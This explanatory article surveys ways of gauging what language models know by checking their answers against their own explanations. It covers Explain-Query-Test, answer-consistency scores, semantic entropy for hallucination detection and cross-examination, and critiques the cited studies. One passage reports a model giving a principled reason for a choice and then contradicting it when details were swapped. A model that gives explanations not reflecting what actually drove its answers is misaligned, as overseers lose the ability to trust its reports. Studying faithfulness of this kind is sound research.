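# Using the consistency between a language model's explanations and its answers to gauge what it knows

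## What is being measured, and why explanations are used

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The usual way to find out what a model knows is to give it an exam with an answer key written by people. Over the past few years, researchers have developed another method, which checks whether the model's answers agree with its own explanations. An evaluator asks the model to explain a subject, then opens a new conversation in which the model cannot see its explanation and asks a question whose answer follows from that explanation. The model's consistency score is the share of these later answers that agree with the explanations.

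For example, an evaluator might ask a model to explain half-life, the time in which half of the atoms in a radioactive sample decay. The model writes that each half-life leaves half of what was there at its start. In a fresh conversation, the evaluator asks what fraction of a sample remains after three half-lives. The model's explanation implies that the answer is half of a half of a half, or one eighth.

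| Explanation | Later answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "One eighth": agrees | The model can use the rule it stated, or it remembers a common textbook exercise |
| Right | "One sixth", perhaps from multiplying two by three: disagrees | The model can recite the rule but not apply it, or it slipped once |
| Wrong: each half-life removes half of the original amount | "Nothing": agrees | A settled misconception |
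| Wrong, in the same way | "One eighth": disagrees | The model solves such problems better than it explains them, or has no settled view |

An evaluator who counts only agreement records the misconception as a success and the correct answer in the last row as a failure. How much this matters depends on how often each outcome occurs. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports the frequencies for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. It measured consistency among a model's answers to a question and three variants of it, rather than agreement with an explanation, but the four possible outcomes are the same. Of 23,170 observations, 84.5% were consistent and right, 6.8% inconsistent and right, 3.5% inconsistent and wrong, and 5.2% consistent and wrong. Consistent answers were therefore wrong about 6% of the time and inconsistent ones about 34%, so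 consistency is some evidence that an answer is right. But 60% of the wrong answers were consistent, and a check based only on agreement can't detect them.

Reasoning at length before answering may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on.

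### What it means to say that a model knows something

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, and the word is even less precise when researchers apply it to a program. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restated five philosophical definitions for language models. Much of the earlier research had relied on a weak one, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". A stricter definition also requires the model to accept whatever follows from the fact and to accept nothing that contradicts it.

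Fierro and colleagues used the stricter definition to test whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, knew that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore did not know the fact by the strict definition, but it did by a more practical one, which requires only that a belief lead to correct predictions most of the time. The 105 people Fierro and colleagues surveyed, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, also disagreed about whether models know things. Of the philosophers, 54% said that the models of the day did not, compared with 31% of the computer scientists.

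Tests that use only a model's outputs don't have to settle that dispute. They need only a working definition, under which a model knows something to the extent that it answers correctly when the question is reworded and when it is asked closely related questions. This definition can be applied more or less strictly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats knowledge as accessible if at least one wording of a question gets the right answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, computed both the most lenient and the strictest measures, which are the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording and the share that it gets right in all of them.

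One correct answer is weak evidence because of the distance between those limits. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and found that rewording questions typically moved average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The strongest models of late 2026 still show a gap of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models tasks that most people find easy, each in four versions. The best five models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single tries, but got all four versions right four times in a row for only 86% of tasks. Because at least one model had already failed each task, the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

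A wrong answer is also imperfect evidence of what a model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) paired each right answer with plausible wrong ones and defined knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which a score drawn from the model is higher for the right answer. In the half-life example, "one eighth" would have to score higher than "one sixth", "nothing" and other wrong answers. The researchers tested three small open models and trained a simple classifier to compute the score from the models' internal states. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

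A model can give a fluent explanation of a concept without being able to apply it. Half-life, for example, has a standard definition that appears in many textbooks, and a model can simply reproduce it. This would be odd in a person, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. People misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and also write faulty haikus, so a correct definition rules out that misunderstanding. The same inference works for models only if they misunderstand concepts as people do. The seven models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an instance of a concept they had defined correctly.

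Readers are poor judges of the difference. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Once they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

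### Accuracy, consistency, confidence and faithfulness

Accuracy and consistency are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right by an outside standard. If the question is how much of a sample remains after three half-lives, "one eighth" is right whatever the model wrote earlier. Consistency is whether the model's answers match its own explanations. A model that explains half-life wrongly and then answers "nothing", as its explanation implies, is consistent but inaccurate.

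Confidence is the estimated probability that a particular answer is right, say 90% for "one eighth". Steyvers and colleagues took it from the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others, but an evaluator can also ask the model for a figure. Evaluators can check whether confidence is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. Confidence overlaps with consistency when evaluators ask a model the same question many times and use the rate of agreement as the confidence figure. This method fails on what *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning in all 15 further samples.

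Faithfulness is the extent to which the reasons a model gives for its own answer reflect what actually produced that answer. Suppose a model answers "one eighth" and explains that it halved the sample three times, when in fact it reproduced the answer to a familiar exercise. The explanation is correct physics and agrees with the answer, but it is unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, because a persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output.

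Researchers disagree about whether comparing a model's outputs can measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that it cannot, because consistent outputs are necessary for faithfulness but do not guarantee it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take the more practical view that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the vehicle continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle. Both sides can count this case against the explanation,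 but they disagree about how much credit an explanation deserves when no such contradiction is found.

### Why the later question comes without the explanation

If the explanation of half-life includes the sentence "after three half-lives one eighth remains" and stays in the model's context, the model can copy the answer. Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured how large this effect can be in *Can I understand what I create?* They asked models to write a paragraph with an exact number of words and then to say how many words it had. When the second question came in a separate run, GPT-4's count matched the requested number 3% of the time. When the original request was still in context, the count matched every time, because GPT-4 could read the number in the request.

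Information can still leak into the later question when it is asked in a fresh conversation. When Tan and colleagues told the models to act as experts in counting, the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 0 to 63% because it had begun stating a word count inside the paragraph, which was part of the later question. The stated counts were no better than before, and the requested, actual and reported numbers never all matched. To avoid a related problem, the instructions in *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) require every later question to make sense by itself, without phrases such as "according to the text".

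Some researchers deliberately leave the earlier text in view. In one experiment in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), models wrote a passage and then answered multiple-choice questions with the passage still in view. Errors in this setup suggest trouble with reading and are little evidence of what the model could have answered from memory.

### Why evaluators turn to explanations

The main practical reason for using explanations is that they reduce the human work needed to test a model. Tan and colleagues point out that most benchmarks take a great deal of such work, often by specialists who can tell whether an answer is correct. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro need only a list of topics, since the model writes the explanation, the questions and the answer key. According to Zhang and colleagues, confidentiality and compliance rules often prevent firms in fields such as finance from sharing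 answer keys. The tests also run through an ordinary chat window, whereas the classifier of Gekhman and colleagues requires access to a model's internal states. Evaluators can also apply the tests to topics too new or too narrow for anyone to have written an exam on them. However, an answer key written by the model can contain the model's own mistakes.

Explanations suit this purpose better than isolated statements because a single explanation implies the answers to many questions. For example, the rule for half-life determines how much of any radioactive substance remains after three half-lives or after ten, so the evaluator can ask about cases that don't appear in the explanation.

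The tests also draw on an idea from human learning. Tan and colleagues and *The Generative AI Paradox* both start from the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Tan and colleagues reverse this and ask whether a model understands what it has created. They reason that a truthful person who has made up a question and its answer should score close to 100% when somebody else asks the same question. *The Generative AI Paradox* likens questions about a model's own text to an oral examination, but it also gives a reason to doubt the parallel. People nearly always need some understanding before they can produce expert work, whereas models are trained to reproduce it directly.

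### Chance correction and correlation

Guessing inflates a raw consistency score. If the later question has two options, a model that picks at random will agree with its earlier statement half of the time. Chance correction removes this advantage. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use the standard formula:

corrected score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

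An observed agreement of 75% on yes-or-no questions becomes (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. A negative result means agreement was lower than guessing would produce.

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they have no straight-line relation. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro compared models' scores on quizzes the models had written themselves with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and found r = 0.361. High scores on one test tended to go with high scores on the other, with many exceptions. The square of r is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, here about 13%.

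### The forms of test

The tests differ in what the model produces first, in what the evaluator asks later, and in what serves as the standard of comparison. With radioactive decay as the subject, the main forms look like this:

| What comes first | What the evaluator asks later | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model explains half-life | Quiz questions that the model wrote from its explanation | The answer key that the model wrote with them |
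| The model writes a passage about carbon-14 | A question about each claim, such as how long the half-life of carbon-14 is | The claim in the passage |
| The model defines half-life | Tasks that use the concept, such as picking out the decay curve with a half-life of five days | An outside answer key or human graders |
| The model writes a problem whose answer should be one eighth | To solve the problem, or to judge whether the answer is one eighth | The property that the evaluator asked for |
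| The model answers a question and gives its reasons | A similar question with some details changed | The prediction of an observer who has read the reasons |

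## Explain-Query-Test: quizzing a model on its own explanation

In Explain-Query-Test (EQT), a model explains a concept, writes a multiple-choice quiz from its explanation, and later takes the quiz without seeing the explanation. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro introduced the method in January 2025 and tested it on five models from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the scores are out of date, but evaluators can use the same procedure on newer models.

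### The four prompts

For each concept, the evaluator gives the model four kinds of prompt:

1. The first asks for a detailed explanation of the concept, with its background, key principles, applications and examples.
2. The second contains that explanation and asks for a multiple-choice question with one or several right options. The question and all its options must rest only on the explanation but make sense without it. The model also lists the letters of the right options, and this list becomes the answer key.
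3. The third asks for a rewording of the question that keeps its meaning. The model produces three of these.
4. The last contains a question and its options, without the explanation, and asks the model to select every correct option. The model answers the original question and all three rewordings.

The score is the share of answers that match the key. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro call this accuracy, but it measures consistency, because the model wrote the key. They report no human check of the explanations, questions or keys.

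The paper includes one worked example, from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The concept was graph theory, the branch of mathematics that studies networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). GPT-4o wrote a question about the field's key characteristics with ten options, which the table below paraphrases. The last column compares each option with the explanation as printed in the paper.

| Option | Claim | Key | Explanation |
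|---|---|---|---|
| A | Graph theory uses vertices and edges to model relationships | Right | Same claim |
| B | It deals only with weighted graphs | Wrong | Lists several other types |
| C | It began with Euler's work on the bridges of Königsberg | Right | Same claim |
| D | It includes complete graphs, in which an edge joins every pair of vertices | Right | No mention |
| E | The edges of a directed graph run both ways | Wrong | They run one way |
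| F | It is mainly for biology and has little use in computer science | Wrong | Computer science is a field of application |
| G | Cycles and paths are basic to understanding connectedness | Right | Defines connectedness by paths alone |
| H | It ignores algorithms for exploring graphs | Wrong | No mention |
| I | A multigraph can have several edges between the same two vertices | Right | Same claim |
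| J | It dates from the late 20th century | Wrong | It dates from the 18th century |

GPT-4o's key was A, C, D, G and I, and GPT-4o later selected exactly those five. Ten options allow 1,023 different selections, so blind guessing is implausible. But we can learn little from the match about the link between the explanation and the answer, because the right options are introductory facts that GPT-4o could have known however it had explained the subject. The word "exclusively" in option B is also a clue that the option is wrong. Nor does the question require applying graph theory, such as finding a path through a small network. It is closer to asking whether half-life has to do with radioactive decay than to asking how much of a sample remains after three half-lives.

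GPT-4o also seems not to have followed its instructions, since options D and H have no basis in the printed explanation. But that explanation lacks the examples the first prompt asks for, so the paper may show a shortened version.

### Results, and whether the method can rank models

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro. Each concept had five original questions, and each of those had three rewordings. That makes 1,400 original questions and 5,600 questions in total per model. The models were GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

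Scores on the self-written quizzes were generally lower than on MMLU-Pro. The paper's plot covers roughly 50% to 90% on MMLU-Pro and 30% to 70% on EQT. The correlation of 0.361 between the two has a p-value of 0.003, which means that two unrelated sets of scores would produce a correlation this large about three times in a thousand. In the first version of the paper and on the preprint's abstract page, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro wrote that the scores correlate "strongly". They used "moderately" in the abstracts of the revised paper and the version they presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. "Moderately" is a fairer description of the correlation, which did not change between versions.

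The p-value matches a correlation calculated from 65 data points, which is five models times the 13 subjects in the paper's bar chart (computer science is missing). Each point is therefore one model's result in one subject. The calculation treats the points as independent, but they come from only five models, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.13 to 0.56.

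According to Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, EQT "can be used to rank models" without any test data. A correlation of this kind can't establish that, because it mixes differences between models with differences between subjects. Suppose one model scores 90% in biology and 60% in law on MMLU-Pro, and another scores 80% and 50%. On their own quizzes, the first scores 60% and 40%, and the second scores 65% and 45%. Across these four pairs of scores, r is 0.84, because both models do worse in law on both tests. But the quizzes rank the second model above the first in both subjects, the reverse of their order on MMLU-Pro.

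Something similar seems to have happened with the real models. In *MMLU-Pro+*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi (2024) tested the same five models on a modified version of MMLU-Pro and listed how far each had dropped from its original score. Adding the drops back gives the original scores. Excluding computer science, where o1-preview's original score is missing, they average 81.7% for o1-preview, 76.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 74.5% for GPT-4o, 71.9% for Llama and 66.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On EQT, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro found GPT-4o in the lead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind, and o1-preview below both, even though it had led MMLU-Pro by almost six points.

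They also compared the rankings subject by subject. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same rank on both tests most often, and GPT-4o least often. Even if r = 0.361 described differences between models, it would be too weak to rank them dependably. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of that size means that two randomly chosen results fall in the same order on both tests about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

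One reason to expect poor rankings is that each model answers a different set of questions. A model that writes shallow explanations and easy questions can outscore a better model that writes harder ones. Evaluators could reduce this problem by having every model take every other model's quiz, but they would then need to know whether each answer key was correct.

The models' scores fell furthest in subjects where they had done well on MMLU-Pro, such as biology and psychology, and less in law and engineering. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro suggest that high benchmark scores can hide a lack of deeper understanding. But this pattern tends to appear when two sets of scores are only weakly related, because some of the highest scores on the first test are partly luck or reflect strengths that the second test does not measure. If both sets of scores are equally spread out and the correlation between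 them is r, the correlation between the first score and the size of the drop is √((1 − r)/2), whatever the tests measure. For r = 0.361, that is 0.57.

### One right option or several

A good deal of the drop may come from the question format. *MMLU-Pro* has up to ten options per question and emphasizes reasoning more than its predecessor, MMLU, but only one option is right. In EQT, several options may be right, and the model has to work out how many.

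How much this matters depends on how partly correct selections were scored, which the paper does not state. Its formula divides the number of "correct answers" by the number of questions, which suggests all-or-nothing scoring. If GPT-4o had selected A, C, D and G in the graph theory example but left out I, it would have earned nothing under that rule. It would have earned four fifths under the Jaccard index, which divides the number of options in both the selection and the answer key by the number in either.

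*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on 1,604 questions that each had at least two right options. OpenAI's o3 selected exactly the right set 42% of the time, the best result among 27 models, but its average Jaccard index was 74%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32% and 67%, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 30% and 67%. The models usually selected too few options. Telling three of them how many options were right raised their average share of exact matches from 33% to 54%, so many of the errors came from selecting the wrong number of options. The questions often involved long passages, including legal documents, so these figures may not apply to EQT.

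*MMLU-Pro+* gives closer evidence, because it changes the format while keeping most of the content. For 3,718 questions, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had GPT-4o write a second correct option, then added an option stating that both were correct. A model still chose one option, but now had to identify two true statements. On these questions, the five models later tested in EQT lost 13 to 31 percentage points. On other questions, the researchers added a combined option that was false, and the same models lost at most 8.4 points, so the longer list of options was not the main difficulty. The researchers checked only a sample of 100 from each group by hand, so some of the new options may have been faulty.

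A loss of 13 to 31 points is large enough to account for much of the gap between MMLU-Pro and EQT, but it does not explain the whole pattern. In *MMLU-Pro+*, the five models lost 12 to 26 points in chemistry under the new format but only 5 to 12 in psychology, one of the subjects where they lost most on EQT. Errors in the answer keys the models wrote themselves could account for some of the remainder. To separate these causes, an evaluator could limit each generated question to one right option and have experts check a sample of the keys.

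### The Answer Consistency Score

The rewordings serve a second purpose. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro used them to measure whether a model gives the same answer however the evaluator phrases the question. Their Answer Consistency Score, or ACS, is

ACS = 1 − (|U| − 1) / |A|

where |A| is the number of answers and |U| is the number of different answers among them. One original question and three rewordings give |A| = 4. The table shows every kind of result for questions with a single answer letter. The third column gives the share of the six possible pairs of answers that agree, which is a common alternative measure.

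| Four answers | ACS | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| A, A, A, C | 0.75 | 3 of 6 |
| A, A, C, C | 0.75 | 2 of 6 |
| A, A, C, D | 0.50 | 1 of 6 |
| A, C, D, E | 0.25 | 0 of 6 |

When all the answers are different, the score is 1/|A|, not 0 as the paper states. Four different answers, for example, give 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. This is the lowest possible score, so the minimum depends on how many rewordings the evaluator uses. Dividing by |A| − 1 instead of |A| would make it 0. The formula also counts only how many different answers there are, so it gives the same score to a model that departs once from its usual answer (A, A, A, C) and to one that is evenly split (A, A, C, C). The share of answer pairs that agree distinguishes these cases.

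The average scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.97, which looks high partly because the scale starts at 0.25. Each additional answer in a set of four lowers the score by 0.25, so the averages set limits on how many questions drew more than one answer:

| Model | Average ACS | Questions with any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 4% to 12% |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 7% to 20% |
| Llama 405B | 0.92 | 11% to 32% |
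| o1-preview | 0.91 | 12% to 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 20% to 60% |

The upper limits apply if no question drew more than two different answers, and the lower limits apply if every question with disagreement drew four. For questions with several correct options, the paper doesn't specify how much two selections must differ to count as different answers. If it compared whole selections, omitting one of five letters would count as much as choosing five entirely different ones.

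The ACS doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer four times scores 1. The rewording is also a mild test, because EQT's prompt rewords the question but not the options. In the graph theory example, the options are complete statements that a model can judge without reading the question. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites findings that models generally beat chance when they see only the options, and that changing the order of the options, or even adding a space at the end of the question, can affect their answers. A model that tends to pick certain positions would look perfectly consistent as long as the options stayed in place. Shuffling the options and comparing the text of the chosen ones instead of their letters would expose this tendency.

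### The argument that a high score validates the method

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro also give a formal argument for EQT. They write K for the model's internal knowledge and treat each step of the test as a function:

E = g(K), Q = h(E), A = f(Q)

E is the explanation, Q the set of questions and A the set of answers. All three derive from K, and the paper argues that this shared origin keeps them aligned even if the explanation or the questions contain minor flaws. On this view, a high score shows that

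f(h(g(K))) ≈ K

or, in words, that the answers reproduce the knowledge from which the explanation came. The model's knowledge is then robust and self-consistent, and EQT has captured it faithfully. A low score shows a mismatch somewhere in the loop.

A model's explanation, questions and answers all come from its internal knowledge, even when it scores low. Inferring from this shared origin that they will agree assumes what the test is meant to find out. If a shared origin guaranteed agreement, no model could score low and there would be no reason to run the test.

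The paper also does not define what the approximation sign means in its formula, where the left side is a set of option letters and the right side is everything the model has stored about the subject. The evaluator compares the answers with the answer key, which does not appear in the equations. A high score therefore shows that the answers match the key, but both can be wrong, as with the half-life misconception.

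Another assumption in the argument is that withholding the explanation guarantees that the score reflects reasoning and not surface patterns. Withholding it prevents copying, but the model could still use clues in the options, or rely on the same memorised textbook sentence both when explaining and when answering.

The argument about low scores is more careful and lists three possible causes: an incomplete or incorrect explanation, a badly constructed question, and weak reasoning when the model answers. For example, if the answer key is wrong, a model loses a point for answering correctly. The score alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the gap reveals "fundamental limitations" in how models represent knowledge and reason.

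Validating a method takes evidence beyond its own scores, whether they are high or low. For EQT, the main outside evidence is the correlation of 0.361 between its scores and MMLU-Pro scores.

### Newer models and reworded questions

Nobody seems to have published a replication of EQT on 2026 models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses the most similar recent measure. A model explains its answer, then writes five questions from the explanation in a separate session. The evaluator shows it each question with the explanation and asks whether the explanation contains enough information to answer the question. If the model judges the explanation sufficient for four of the five questions, the score is 0.8. The model never has to answer the questions, so the score measures how complete the explanation is, not what the model knows without it.

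*Humanity's First Exam* provides better current evidence on rewording. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four closely related tasks for it, such as counting objects in a picture or following simple rules for rearranging text. Within a group, the versions differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The right answer may change with these details, so the paper measures the probability that a model is right every time, according to an outside answer key, rather than whether its answers agree.

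Each of the 18 models answered every version six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for a group is the product of these values for its four versions. With 24 right answers out of 24, the score is 1. With one wrong answer, one of the versions has c = 5 and a value of 5/15, so the score for the whole group falls to one third. This is far stricter than the ACS, and it treats repeated errors differently: a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect ACS but a score of 0 here.

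The averages ranged from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, but would have scored 67.4% without refusals and other failures to answer. Tasks with images were harder. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only groups, which are closer to EQT's quizzes, and 64% to 89% on groups with images.

Changing Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but raised its score on visual tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Evaluators who report a model's consistency should therefore also report its reasoning setting.

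Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures in only one of the four wordings. Failing one wording only weakly predicted failing another, so an evaluator who uses rewording to check a model's knowledge learns a good deal from each additional wording.

The best model's errors show why repeating a question is no substitute for rewording it. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of the tasks right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right in all four. It almost always succeeded every time or failed every time, so asking the same question again would have revealed very few of its errors. Yet it could solve at least one version in every group. Results were more mixed across all 18 models. About half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six tries, and half from tasks that it sometimes got right.

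Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group of spatial tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together had only 11. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the task was unambiguous, so a particular detail of that version evidently made it harder. In EQT, the model writes the rewordings and nobody checks them, so consistency could also drop because a rewording changed the question's meaning.

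Some failures occurred within a single response. Kelly and colleagues identified 132 cases, mostly from the smallest models, in which a model made a mistake in carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

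## Checking single claims by asking about them again

Explain-Query-Test produces one score for a whole subject, but someone reading a model's long answer usually wants to know which statements to doubt. Evaluators can apply the same idea to single statements by splitting the answer into claims, turning each claim into a question, asking the model that question several times without showing it the claim, and comparing the new answers with the claim. Suppose a model writes that carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years. If it later answers 5,730, 5,370 and 8,000 years when asked for that half-life, it was probably guessing.

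Researchers developed these methods to find hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The best-known method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They looked for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick each word. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a wrong answer that persists under every rewording of the question.

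### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a set of outcomes is spread. Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers to the same question, group the answers that have the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, and the sum runs over all groups. Two answers belong to the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "5,730 years" and "It is about 5,730 years" count as one answer. Without the grouping, differences in wording would look like uncertainty about the fact.

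In the standard version, p(c) comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers in the group. Some companies do not reveal these, so there is also a discrete version, in which p(c) is simply the group's share of the sampled answers. If ten answers split five, three and two, the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy |
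|---|---|
| 10-0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 0.33 |
| 5-5 | 0.69 |
| 5-3-2 | 1.03 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

Only the sizes of the groups matter. The 5-3-2 split scores 1.03 whichever group is right, and ten identical wrong answers score 0.

The method can also group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these into separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

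Farquhar and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on short answers, using six open models and five sets of questions. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning.

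### Applying it to biographies

A biography contains many facts, so one entropy score for the whole text would not show which of them to doubt. Nor does it help much to have the model write each sentence again, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere, and then took these steps:

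1. GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 claims. The researchers checked them by hand and found 45 false.
2. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. Its instructions ruled out yes-or-no questions and told it not to use specific facts from the claim.
3. GPT-4 gave three short answers to each question. It could see the biography up to that point, but not the claim.
4. For each question, a smaller model grouped the three answers and the original claim by meaning, and the researchers computed the entropy. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they assigned the maximum score.
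5. The average over the six questions became the claim's score.

This score separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

Each question produces four items to group, so its entropy can take only five values: 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39. A three-to-one split scores 0.56 whether the item that differs is the original claim or one of the new answers. A model that wrote "5,370 years" and then answered "5,730 years" three times would get the same score as a model that wrote "5,730 years" and then repeated it in two of three answers. The first case is much stronger evidence against the claim, because all three answers agree with each other and contradict it. An evaluator could tell these cases apart by also checking which group contains the claim.

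The procedure takes a lot of computation because it requires 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation needed for semantic entropy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a better statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes a classifier that learns to predict whether semantic entropy will be high or low. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses a variant that needs no questions. It samples several continuations from the same point in a text and groups them by meaning. The continuations may drift to different subjects, as rewritten sentences do.

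Scores also depend on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. According to *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), too much randomness inflates the entropy and too little can hide real inconsistencies. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) report that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of hallucinations that Mistral models produced with apparent certainty. Evaluators should therefore use the same temperature for all the claims they compare.

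### Cross-examination, verification and indirect questions

Several methods from 2023 use other ways of questioning the model. The models in these experiments are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) based the method in *LM vs LM* on courtroom cross-examination. An examiner model receives a claim and writes questions for the model that made it. The examiner can write follow-up questions for up to five rounds before it labels the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can fill both roles with different instructions. In one example, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The model's answers gave Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family, and the examiner labeled the claim incorrect.

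The researchers scored the examiner by F1, which combines precision (the share of rejected claims that were false) and recall (the share of false claims that were rejected). When ChatGPT examined its own claims on PopQA, a set of factual questions, a majority vote over three examinations scored 85.4. The best simpler method, telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, scored 65.2. But the simpler methods are a weak comparison, because all of them scored lower than the 70.5 that rejecting every claim would have scored, given that 54.4% of the claims were false.

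Cohen and colleagues also credit the follow-up questions with a large improvement, but most of it probably came from repeating the examination. For GPT-3, they compare a score of 78.0 on one set of questions with 68.3 when the examiner asked no follow-ups. The 78.0 came from the three-examination vote, however, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. Across the four sets of questions, follow-ups added only 0.2 to 3.9 points to a single examination.

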